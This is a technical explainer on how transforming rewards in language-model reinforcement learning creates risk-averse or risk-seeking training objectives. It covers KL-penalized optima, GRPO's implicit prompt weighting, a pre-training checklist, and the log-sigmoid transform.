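# Risk attitudes created by transforming rewards in language-model training

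## Rewards, sampled outputs and what a risk attitude means here

Developers finish training most large language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model samples its answers at random, its scores on the same question vary. The usual method averages these scores. Other methods transform the scores before averaging them, or score several answers together. The choice of method determines whether training favours uniformly decent answers or a few excellent ones among many bad ones. Economists call someone risk averse if they value a gamble below its average payoff, and risk seeking if they value it above.

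For language models, terms like "risk-averse" describe the training objective, not the temperament of the finished model. A model trained with a risk-averse objective may still recommend buying lottery tickets if that advice scored well during training.

### The training objective

A prompt $x$ is the text the model receives, and an output $y$ is the text it writes in reply. The language model is a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Sixteen runs on the same prompt will usually give sixteen different outputs. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores a whole output.

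In classic reinforcement learning an agent acts many times in an environment that changes with each action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how the language-model version simplifies this. One prompt and one output make a complete episode, the output does not determine the next prompt, and the reward covers the entire output instead of each word. (Conversations and agent tasks with many turns can need the longer form.) What remains is a one-step problem, with the objective

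$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y),$$

the average reward over prompts and over the outputs that the policy samples for them.

Sampling text is not differentiable, so training uses the policy gradient. The trainer samples outputs, computes the gradient of each one's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and multiplies that gradient by a number called the advantage. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, the advantage is the reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy and leaves its expected value unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sample itself. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the leave-one-out version, in which each sample's baseline is the mean reward of the other samples for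 the same prompt. If four samples earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. In code, changing the risk attitude usually means changing these advantages.

Most training runs that use a learned reward also include a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_0$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

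The KL divergence averages $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero when the two policies agree. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the KL penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward instead of improving. A smaller KL coefficient $\gamma$ lets the policy move further. Lambert writes this coefficient as $\beta$, and Liu and colleagues write it as $\tau$. Below, $\gamma$ always means the KL coefficient and $\beta$ means the risk parameter.

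### Where rewards come from, and what they leave open

For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs tests and returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward on a prompt $x$ is then the policy's success rate $p(x)$.

For helpfulness, tone or harmlessness no such program exists. People compare pairs of outputs instead, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption:

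$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two outputs' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. A difference of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% probability that they prefer the output with the higher reward. Adding any constant $C(x)$ to the rewards of all outputs for a prompt $x$ leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The rewards therefore have no fixed zero, so a score of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a score of 1 on another.

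Comparisons measure how reliably people prefer one output to another, not how much the improvement is worth. An output that only corrects a single typo might win nearly every comparison with the original, while a far more useful answer might win only 80% because annotators disagree about what they wanted.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities." They compare an output that people prefer to a reference answer 99% of the time with one that people prefer to it 99.9% of the time. If the reference was already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two outputs. Yet their Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 2.3, slightly more than the gap between an output that ties with the reference and one that beats it 90% of the time. With $\gamma=1$,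 training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the 99.9% output relative to the 99% one by about ten.

Someone therefore has to supply the valuation. A reward transform is an increasing function $u$ that training applies to the reward before averaging, so the objective contains $\mathbb{E}\,u(r)$ in place of $\mathbb{E}\,r$. Because $u$ is increasing, it preserves the ranking of outputs. Leaving the reward unchanged is also a choice, $u(r) = r$, and nothing in the comparisons justifies it over any other increasing function.

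### Lotteries and expected utility

In economics a lottery is a set of payoffs with probabilities attached. Expected-utility theory values it by passing each payoff through a utility function and averaging the results. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* sets out the standard results. A concave $u$ is one whose slope falls as the payoff rises, so each further unit adds less. For such a function Jensen's inequality gives

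$$\mathbb{E}\,u(r)\le u(\mathbb{E}\,r),$$

which means that the lottery is worth no more than its own mean received for sure. A convex $u$, with a rising slope, reverses the inequality. The certainty equivalent $c$ puts the comparison back into units of reward: it is the sure reward that satisfies $u(c)=\mathbb{E}\,u(r)$. An objective is risk averse if $c$ never exceeds the mean, risk seeking if $c$ never falls below it, and risk neutral if the two always coincide. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, carry this reading of concave, convex and linear functions over to the rewards used in language-model training.

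Suppose that half of a policy's outputs on some prompt earn 0 and half earn 4, for a mean of 2. Under $u(r)=\sqrt r$ the expected utility is $(0+2)/2=1$, so the certainty equivalent is 1. A policy that reliably earned 1.5 would score higher, despite its lower mean. Under $u(r)=r^2$ the expected utility is 8 and the certainty equivalent is about 2.83, so a policy that reliably earned 2.5 would score lower than the original policy.

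The analogy with economics is imperfect because an investor chooses among lotteries that the market offers, while a policy sets the probabilities itself. An unconstrained policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, which is the same for every increasing $u$. The curvature of $u$ therefore matters only when the policy's outputs still vary in reward, for instance because the KL penalty maintains that variation.

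How curved is a transform? The second derivative $u''$ alone is a poor measure, since multiplying $u$ by 10 multiplies it by 10 and changes no choice between lotteries. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient divides the scale out:

$$A(r)=-\frac{u''(r)}{u'(r)}.$$

It is positive where $u$ is concave, negative where $u$ is convex and zero for a straight line. The measure goes back to Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and to Kenneth Arrow, who introduced it at about the same time. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, stress that it is local, a property of $u$ at one particular level of wealth. For a small gamble around a mean $m$, the amount by which the certainty equivalent falls short of the mean is roughly

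$$\tfrac12\,A(m)\times\text{variance}.$$

For the square root, $A(r)=1/(2r)$, which is 0.25 at a reward of 2. A coin flip between 1.5 and 2.5 has variance 0.25, so the formula gives a shortfall of 0.031, close to the exact figure of 0.032. For the flip between 0 and 4, it gives 0.5, but the exact shortfall is 1. Language-model rewards often vary widely, so the formula is better for comparing transforms than for computing what a given lottery is worth.

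Pratt also proved that three definitions of $u$ being more risk averse than $v$ are equivalent: $u$ has the larger coefficient everywhere, $u$ is a concave function of $v$, and $u$'s certainty equivalent is at least as far below the mean as $v$'s for every lottery. This helps when a pipeline combines several transforms, because applying a concave function to the output of another transform cannot make the result less risk averse. A transform's coefficient can also change sign. An S-shaped transform such as $\sigma(r)$ is convex below its midpoint and concave above it, so it encourages gambles among poor outputs and discourages them among good ones.

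The scale of $u$, which economists can ignore, matters when training with a KL penalty because doubling $u$ has the same effect on the trained policy as halving $\gamma$. A comparison between two transforms at the same $\gamma$ may therefore mix a difference in risk attitude with a difference in how far the policy moved.

### Bending values or weighting ranks

There are two ways to build a risk attitude, and *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes both. Expected utility applies a utility function to the payoffs and averages the results. The other method leaves the payoffs as they are and reweights their probabilities. It comes from Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), which replaced expected utility's assumption about mixing probabilities with one about mixing payments. In Yaari's theory, an outcome's weight depends on its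 rank from worst to best.

A risk attitude can be expressed as a distortion function $h$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is applied to the cumulative probability $F(r)$, the chance of a reward no higher than $r$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the ordinary mean, $h(\tau)=\tau$, and CVaR, $h(\tau)=\min(\tau/\alpha,1)$, as special cases. CVaR is the mean reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The expected highest reward among $k$ samples, max@k, is another special case, with $h(\tau)=\tau^k$, because all $k$ samples fall at or below $r$ with probability $F(r)^k$. A concave $h$ shifts weight towards bad outcomes, and a convex $h$ shifts it towards good ones.

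The two routes can look alike on one lottery and separate once the rewards shift. These are the certainty equivalents of the same coin flip before and after adding 100 to both outcomes:

| Valuation | 0 or 4 | 100 or 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 102 |
| Square root of the reward | 1 | 101.99 |
| Square of the reward | 2.83 | 102.02 |
| Mean of the worst half (CVaR, α = 1/2) | 0 | 100 |
| Higher of two samples (max@2) | 3 | 103 |

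After the shift, the square root and the square are almost risk neutral, while CVaR and max@2 only increase by 100. This matters because Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transform of the reward is sensitive to that offset, so a square root could be strongly risk averse on one prompt and nearly neutral on another just because the offsets differ. Transforming reward values therefore requires choosing a reference score for each prompt first, which rank weighting does not need.

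Expected utility scores each output separately, but an output's rank depends on the other outputs, so a trainer that uses ranks needs a group of samples or a running estimate of the distribution.

The two routes differ even more sharply with verifier rewards. If a reward takes only the values 0 and 1, any increasing $u$ only rescales and shifts it, so the risk attitude stays neutral. Rank weighting still has an effect. For example, if a policy succeeds half the time, the better of two samples succeeds three quarters of the time.

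### Three lotteries

So far, the lottery has been the distribution of outputs for a single prompt. *Risk aversion* here means guarding against the policy's own bad samples. For example, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains the policy to raise the average KL-regularized reward among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses to each prompt. It also gives the model $\alpha$ as an input, so that a user can choose the degree of caution after training.

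A different lottery comes from drawing a prompt $x$ at random while the policy stays fixed. The outcome is the policy's success rate on that prompt, $p(x)$. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives of the form $\mathbb{E}_x\, g(p(x))$. The gradient of this objective multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by $g'(p(x))$, the prompt weight. Plain expected reward has $g(p)=p$ and weights all prompts equally. With $g(p)=\log p$ the weight is $1/p$, so a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time gets nine times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. Because the logarithm is concave, this objective is averse to uneven success across prompts.

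A training method can imply a risk attitude without stating one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common family of methods for verifier rewards, subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Sun and colleagues, following earlier work by Davis and Recht, show that for very large groups, ignoring the clipping that limits each update, this amounts to $g(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$, with prompt weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 3.3 for one at either 10% or 90%. The curve is concave below one half and convex above it, so GRPO penalizes uneven success rates among hard prompts and mildly rewards them among prompts that the policy already mostly solves. In CurveRL itself, a prompt's weight depends on how its success rate ranks among those of all the other prompts.

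The remaining lottery is over the true reward for a fixed prompt and output. The reward model returns one number, but it learned from limited and noisy comparisons, so the output's true quality could be quite different. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned model can reliably distinguish their 99% output from their 99.9% one. Suppose two outputs both score 3. One resembles the training comparisons, and its true reward is almost certainly close to 3. The other resembles nothing in them, and its true reward could as easily be 0 or 6. An objective averse to this uncertainty gives the unfamiliar output a lower value. Transforming the score cannot do that, because both scores become $u(3)$. The trainer has to represent the range of possible true rewards and average $u$ over it.

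An objective can be risk averse over one of these lotteries and risk seeking over another. Max@2 is risk seeking over outputs, since it valued the flip between 0 and 4 at 3, above its mean of 2. With a verifier's binary reward, max@2 becomes pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts is correct. Suppose one policy solves each of two prompts half the time, while a second always solves one and never the other. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but the first gets a pass@2 of 75% and the second gets 50%. The same objective is risk averse over prompts because $1-(1-p)^2$ is concave in $p$, the success rate on a prompt.

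*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this pattern in an objective meant to improve exploration. As the risk parameter rises, the method amplifies the advantages of high-reward samples when rewards are continuous, and gives more weight to harder prompts when rewards are 0 or 1. *RiskPO* (2025), which applies a rank-based objective to bundles of several questions, also claims better exploration but calls its updates risk averse. The labels differ at least partly because they refer to different lotteries, the first to the spread of outputs for a single question and the second to results pooled across questions.

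## Testing whether a reward transform will change the trained policy

Whether an increasing transform changes the trained policy depends on what else shapes that policy. In some common setups, the transform has no effect. Before starting a training run, a developer can usually tell whether the transform will change the policy.

### When the transform drops out

Fix a prompt, and suppose that training can set the outputs' probabilities to any values at all, with no penalty. The expected utility is

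$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,u(r(y)),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Moving probability from one output to a higher-scoring one always raises the sum, whatever the increasing $u$, so all of it ends up on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they stress that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it.

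The invariance covers only the optimal policy, so a transform can still change how other policies rank. Suppose three outputs A, B and C have rewards −2, 1 and 3. Under the raw reward, a policy that always writes B scores higher than a coin flip between A and C, by 1 to 0.5. Under the convex transform $e^{r/2}$, the coin flip scores higher, by 2.42 to 1.65. The concave transform $\log\sigma(r)$ (log-sigmoid), derived in the next section, shifts rankings in the opposite direction. Under it, "always B" ranks above a policy that writes A 20% of the time and C 80% of the time, even though the mixture has a higher mean raw reward, 2 to 1. "Always C" ranks first under the raw reward and both transforms.

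Disagreements like these are unavoidable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that only a shift and a positive rescaling of the total reward preserve preferences over lotteries. The disagreements persist even among good policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) considers all policies within some small distance of the best achievable reward. If two non-constant reward functions never rank a pair of those policies in opposite directions, they must rank all of them identically. This result applies to a training run that could stop anywhere near the optimum, but it may not apply to a short list of policies, such as four saved checkpoints.

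Curvature also disappears with verifier rewards, because any $u$ only shifts and rescales a reward that is always 0 or 1:

$$u(r)=u(0)+\big(u(1)-u(0)\big)\,r.$$

Log-sigmoid turns a verifier's rewards of 0 and 1 into −0.69 and −0.31, which shifts them and shrinks the gap between them to 0.38. The shift cancels against the baseline. The rescaling acts like a different learning rate or, with a KL penalty, like a different $\gamma$. Here, it has the same effect on the optimum as keeping the original reward and multiplying $\gamma$ by 2.6. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the rescaling too.

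This argument applies only when the reward has exactly two values. A coding reward that gives 0 for a program that fails to compile, 0.1 for one that only compiles, and 1 for one that passes its tests has three values, so $u$ determines how much compiling is worth relative to passing. The argument also assumes that $u$ acts on one sample at a time. Objectives that score a whole set of samples, such as pass@k, change training even when rewards are 0/1.

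A later training step can cancel a transform too. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace each output's reward with the fraction of base-policy outputs for the same prompt that score below it, counting ties as half. They prove that this quantile is the same for $r$ and for any strictly increasing function of $r$. Such a transform therefore has no effect on the trained policy if it is applied before the ranking step, but transforming the quantile itself can still change the policy.

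### What gives curvature an effect

When the reward for a given output is random, a transform can change which output is best, even for an unrestricted policy. Suppose a language-model judge always gives output D a score of 1, and gives output E a 0 or a 3 with equal probability. E has the higher mean raw reward (1.5 against 1), but D has the higher mean after a log-sigmoid transform (−0.31 against −0.37). If the trainer averages many judgements before applying the transform, E's score settles near 1.5 and E ranks higher with or without the transform. A flaky 0/1 test doesn't cause this disagreement, because the expected transformed reward still rises linearly with the probability of passing.

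Shared parameters also matter, because a network can't set the probabilities for each prompt separately. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards* (Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans, 2016) notes that a given form of policy may be unable to match the theoretical optimum. For example, a small model might only be able to learn one answer length for two prompts. Long answers earn 3 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, while short answers earn 0 on both. Long answers have the higher average raw reward, 0.5 compared with 0. After a log-sigmoid transform, short answers have the higher average, −0.69 compared with −1.09. A model that could tell the prompts apart would give a long answer to the first and a short answer to the second, with or without the transform.

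A reward transform can also change the trained policy when the developer stops training early. Suppose the base policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an output's advantage is its utility minus the average utility. At the start of training, C's advantage is 2.5 times B's under the raw reward, 1.3 times under log-sigmoid and 8.9 times under $e^{r/2}$. All three runs would eventually collapse onto C, but they take different paths, and the developer keeps a policy from somewhere along the path.

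Under an idealized update, the natural policy gradient with no restrictions on the policy, the policy after training time $t$ is exactly proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,u(r(y))}$. This is also the optimum under a KL penalty with $\gamma=1/t$. Real optimizers don't follow this solution exactly, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a similar correspondence. They trained policies against small reward models and scored them with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. Across different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point in KL, so the penalty affected the score much as early stopping would. They caution that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Even so, the curvature of $u$ may affect the trained policy when $\gamma=0$.

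### The optimum under a KL penalty

With an explicit penalty, the effect of a transform has a closed form. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,u(r(y))-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Define a candidate policy by reweighting the base policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(r(y))/\gamma},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{u(r(y))/\gamma}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $u(r(y))=\gamma\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\gamma\log Z$. Put this into the objective, and the terms in $\log\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

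$$\gamma\log Z-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$\pi^*$ is the unique optimum because $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi^*$ as the result of a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. Nachum and colleagues show that an entropy bonus gives the same formula with a uniform distribution in place of $\pi_0$.

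It is easiest to use the formula as a ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_0)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_0)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(r(y_1))-u(r(y_0))}{\gamma}\right).$$

Every output the base policy could produce keeps some probability, so the transform's curvature can still affect the trained policy. With 0/1 rewards, the probability of every correct output rises by the same factor relative to the wrong ones, and the correct outputs keep their base-policy proportions to one another.

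The ratio contains only differences in utility, so adding a constant to every utility on a prompt has no effect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterizes the reward changes that do not change an entropy-regularized policy. For an episode with one prompt and one output, its conditions allow only a constant shift for each prompt.

Changing the direction of the KL penalty can make training more risk seeking even when the reward stays the same. The usual KL averages over the trained policy's outputs, while the "forward" KL averages over the base policy's. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that switching to the forward penalty gives the same optimum as keeping the usual penalty and applying a certain strictly convex, increasing transform to the reward. For A, B and C at $\gamma=1$, the forward penalty on the raw reward gives probabilities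 of 0.097, 0.187 and 0.716, while the usual penalty gives 0.021, 0.344 and 0.635.

### Three outputs under three transforms

The table shows the results of applying the formula to the same three outputs. The last column gives the mean raw reward, whichever transform was used in training.

| Training utility | γ | KL from base | A (reward −2) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
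| Base policy | – | 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | −0.30 |
| Raw reward | 1 | 1.05 | 0.021 | 0.344 | 0.635 | 2.21 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 0.31 | 0.133 | 0.654 | 0.213 | 1.03 |
| exp(r/2) | 1 | 1.27 | 0.062 | 0.179 | 0.759 | 2.33 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.000003 | 0.412 | 0.588 | 2.18 |
| exp(r/2) | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.088 | 0.221 | 0.692 | 2.12 |

At $\gamma=1$, training on the log-sigmoid of the reward leaves the worst output about six times as likely as training on the raw reward does, even though log-sigmoid is concave and ought to be the more cautious choice.

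The gaps between utilities explain why. The raw reward rises by 3 from A to B and by 2 from B to C. Log-sigmoid shrinks these gaps to 1.81 and 0.26. Because both gaps are smaller, training at the same $\gamma$ moves the policy 0.31 from the base instead of 1.05. Log-sigmoid also raises the ratio of the first gap to the second from 1.5 to 6.9, which gives the step from A to B far more weight than the step from B to C. For $e^{r/2}$ the ratio is 0.45.

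Changing $\gamma$ multiplies both gaps by the same factor and leaves their ratio alone. The ratio therefore captures the curvature, and the size of the gaps relative to $\gamma$ captures the strength. (A 0/1 reward has one gap and no ratio, which is another way to see why its curvature disappears.)

Lowering $\gamma$ to about 0.15 brings log-sigmoid up to the raw reward's KL. The worst output's probability then falls to about 3 in a million, and C keeps about 0.59. Matching that KL with the convex transform requires raising $\gamma$ slightly to 1.12, which leaves the worst output at 8.8%. The comparison also works at the lower KL of 0.31, where the raw reward needs $\gamma\approx2.25$ and leaves A at 17%. Log-sigmoid leaves A at 13% with $\gamma=1$, so it was already more cautious at the same KL.

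Among policies with equal KL, the optimum for the raw reward has the highest mean raw reward, so no transform can improve on it by that measure. Here log-sigmoid lowers mean raw reward by 0.03 and nearly eliminates A, which is worthwhile if A is harmful but pointless if A is merely dull.

### Comparing at equal KL

The rule is therefore to compare transforms at equal KL, retuning the penalty coefficient $\gamma$ for each. This shows which policy is best under each utility among those within the same distance of the base. Retuning $\gamma$ makes this comparison possible because, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), an optimum under a fixed KL limit is also an optimum of the penalized problem for some value of $\gamma$. Developers often do part of this retuning already by adjusting $\gamma$ during training to hold the KL near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

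Wang and colleagues followed this rule when they tested log-sigmoid on chat models. In their helpfulness runs, they used settings that correspond to $\gamma$ between about 0.09 and 0.29 for the raw reward, and needed smaller values, between about 0.02 and 0.14, to reach the same KL with the transformed reward. At approximately matched KL, the policy trained on transformed rewards produced fewer outputs with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. The three-output example predicts this pattern, since the transform makes both A and C less likely than they are under the raw reward.

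If runs aren't matched on KL, a transform can look better merely because it slows training. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score first rose with KL and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in the reward model. If one run ends past the peak and another ends near it only because its utilities were smaller, the second run looks better, even though a larger $\gamma$ or an earlier stop might have improved the first just as much. One matched pair isn't enough either, since the ranking of two transforms can change as KL grows. It is better to sweep $\gamma$ for each transform and compare whole curves, as Balashankar and colleagues do with win rates.

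Comparing transforms at equal KL is sound when the optimizer, prompts and base policy stay fixed and only the transform and $\gamma$ vary. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimization algorithms. In their experiments, reinforcement learning had a much higher KL than best-of-N sampling for a similar gain. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward.

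The formula for $\pi^*$ also allows a cheap forecast without any training. Draw $n$ outputs from the base policy for a prompt, score them, and give output $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{u(r_i)/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{u(r_j)/\gamma}}.$$

The weighted sample approximates the trained policy, and $\sum_i w_i\log(n\,w_i)$ estimates its KL. The developer can adjust $\gamma$ until two transforms give the same estimate, then compare their weighted rewards. The estimate cannot exceed $\log n$, which is 4.2 for 64 samples, and it becomes unreliable well below that limit, once a few outputs carry most of the weight. Some of the policies that Wang and colleagues examined had a KL near 14, which is far too large for this method to estimate. But if the forecast shows no difference at a modest KL, the transform probably won't have much effect in a short run.

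When the rewards are quantiles and ties are negligible, the KL can be computed without sampling. Balashankar and colleagues derive it as an integral that depends only on the transform and the coefficient $\gamma$. For example, training on the untransformed quantile with $\gamma=0.1$ gives a KL of 1.30 on every prompt.

### Setting each prompt's zero point

Even when KL is matched, a transform's effect depends on which part of its curve the scores fall on, and that depends on each prompt's arbitrary zero point. If the reward model added 5 to the scores of A, B and C on some prompt, they would become 3, 6 and 8. Log-sigmoid is almost flat in that range, so at $\gamma=1$ the trained policy would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.488, 0.409 and 0.103, close to the base. If it subtracted 5 instead, the scores would be −7, −4 and −2, where log-sigmoid is almost linear. The probabilities would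 then be 0.023, 0.368 and 0.609, close to the result for the raw reward.

Choosing a better $\gamma$ can't fix this, because all prompts share one $\gamma$ and the offset changes the curvature as well as the strength. The ratio between the two utility gaps is 1.6 for the low scores and 21.5 for the high ones. Two runs could have the same average KL even if nearly all of one run's KL came from prompts whose scores happened to be low.

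The remedy is to centre the rewards first, for example on the median reward of several base-policy outputs for the same prompt. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, applying log-sigmoid with the same zero point for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula predicts.

Centring removes the offset but not differences in spread. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 outputs for each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an output's score and its rank varied by prompt. Converting rewards to quantiles removes both the offset and the differences in spread, but it discards the size of the original gaps. Quantile estimates are also noisy when there are few samples. With 100 samples per prompt, their error bound guarantees only that the estimates are within 0.14 of the true quantiles with 95% probability, which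 is coarse for a transform that acts mainly on the best or worst few percent.

### A checklist before training

- Count the distinct rewards that one prompt can produce. With only two, drop the per-sample transform and tune $\gamma$ or the learning rate instead.
- Follow the reward through the code. If a later step converts it to ranks, move the transform after that step.
- Subtract a reference score for each prompt, then plot $u$ over the range of rewards that the base policy actually earns. Where the plot is nearly straight, expect little more than a change in strength.
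- Reweight a batch of base-policy outputs to forecast the result, choosing $\gamma$ separately for each transform so that the estimated KLs agree.
- If the forecasts differ, train the raw and transformed versions with the same optimizer at several values of $\gamma$, and compare their reward distributions at equal measured KL.

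## Limiting the gain from high scores: log-sigmoid and other concave transforms

If those checks show that a transform would change the trained policy, the developer has to choose one. For Bradley–Terry rewards, the best-known candidate is the log-sigmoid of the centred reward, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML 2024. The curve flattens above a chosen reference score, so raising the score of an already good output adds little reward. Wang and colleagues derived the transform from an explicit goal, and a slightly different goal gives a different curve.

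### Deriving the log-sigmoid transform

Suppose that every output is either good or not, and write $G=1$ when it is good. People may disagree, so each output has a probability $p(G=1\mid x,y)$ of being judged good. The goal is a model that writes what the base policy would write if someone threw away all its outputs that weren't good. Bayes' rule gives this target as

$$\pi_0(y\mid x,G=1)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

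In principle, a developer could sample from this distribution without training, by drawing outputs from the base policy, asking someone to judge each one, and returning the first that passes. To make the selection pressure adjustable, Wang and colleagues raise the probability of passing to the power $1/\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=0.1$ has the same effect as requiring ten independent judges to approve the same output.

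The optimum under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u/\gamma}$. This matches the target if $e^{u/\gamma}=p(G=1\mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$, which means

$$u(x,y)=\log p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

The reward model now has to supply the probability. If annotators had labelled single outputs as good or bad, the reward could be the log-odds of "good", and $u$ would be $\log\sigma(r)$. Pairwise comparisons contain no such labels. Wang and colleagues therefore call an output good if a person would prefer it to a reference output $y_{\text{ref}}$ for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability of that is $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, so

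$$u=\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

The prompt's arbitrary offset cancels in $z$. An output that ties with the reference counts as good half the time, so the reference is a soft standard rather than a strict cutoff.

With raw rewards and $\gamma=1$, training raises the odds of the output that people prefer to the reference 99.9% of the time, relative to the 99% one, about tenfold. With this utility, it raises them by a factor of only $0.999/0.99\approx1.01$. At $\gamma=0.1$, which is closer to what people use in practice, the factor is over ten billion for raw rewards and about 1.09 for transformed ones.

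The derivation makes the choice of utility depend on the choice of goal, so it doesn't prove that log-sigmoid is the right utility. Someone who wanted to maximize the chance of a good output, minus the KL penalty, would set $u$ to the probability $\sigma(z)$ rather than its logarithm. The two utilities treat gambles differently. Under the sigmoid, a coin flip between an output with a 1% chance of being good and one with a 99% chance is worth the same as a sure 50% chance. Under log-sigmoid, it is worth about as much as a sure 10% chance.

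### Where log-sigmoid is risk averse

The first two derivatives of log-sigmoid are $u'(z)=1-\sigma(z)$ and $u''(z)=-\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so its Arrow–Pratt coefficient is

$$A(z)=\sigma(z).$$

The degree of risk aversion at a score equals the probability that an output with that score is good. It is 0.05 at $z=-3$, 0.5 at the reference and 0.95 at $z=3$. The curve is almost a straight line with slope 1 well below the reference, and it flattens out well above it, where it is close to $-e^{-z}$. An output can gain at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ by scoring above the reference, but it can lose an unlimited amount by scoring below it.

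So log-sigmoid mainly limits gains. A coin flip between $-6$ and $-2$ has a certainty equivalent of $-4.05$, barely below its mean of $-4$. A flip between 2 and 6 has a certainty equivalent of 2.71, well below its mean of 4. At a fixed $\gamma$, the transform penalizes a disastrous output about as much as the raw reward does. (At equal KL it penalizes one more, as the earlier three-output example showed.)

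A developer who worries mostly about disasters might prefer the mirror image of the log-sigmoid. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses such a transform as a baseline, subtracting a penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls and leaves high rewards almost unchanged. The simplest version, $z-e^{-z}$, has the risk-aversion coefficient $\sigma(-z)$, so it is strongly averse to gambles among bad outputs and nearly neutral among good ones. According to the paper, this approach will probably stop working as training makes bad outputs rarer, because the policy stops sampling them and a penalty on samples can't push their probability any lower.

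### Choosing the reference

The reference score sets where the curve bends. If it is far too high, the transform does little, and if it is far too low, the transform flattens nearly all differences between scores, as happened with the shifted scores in the previous section. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference score that represents a good response, is achievable for the model, and is in a range where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions.

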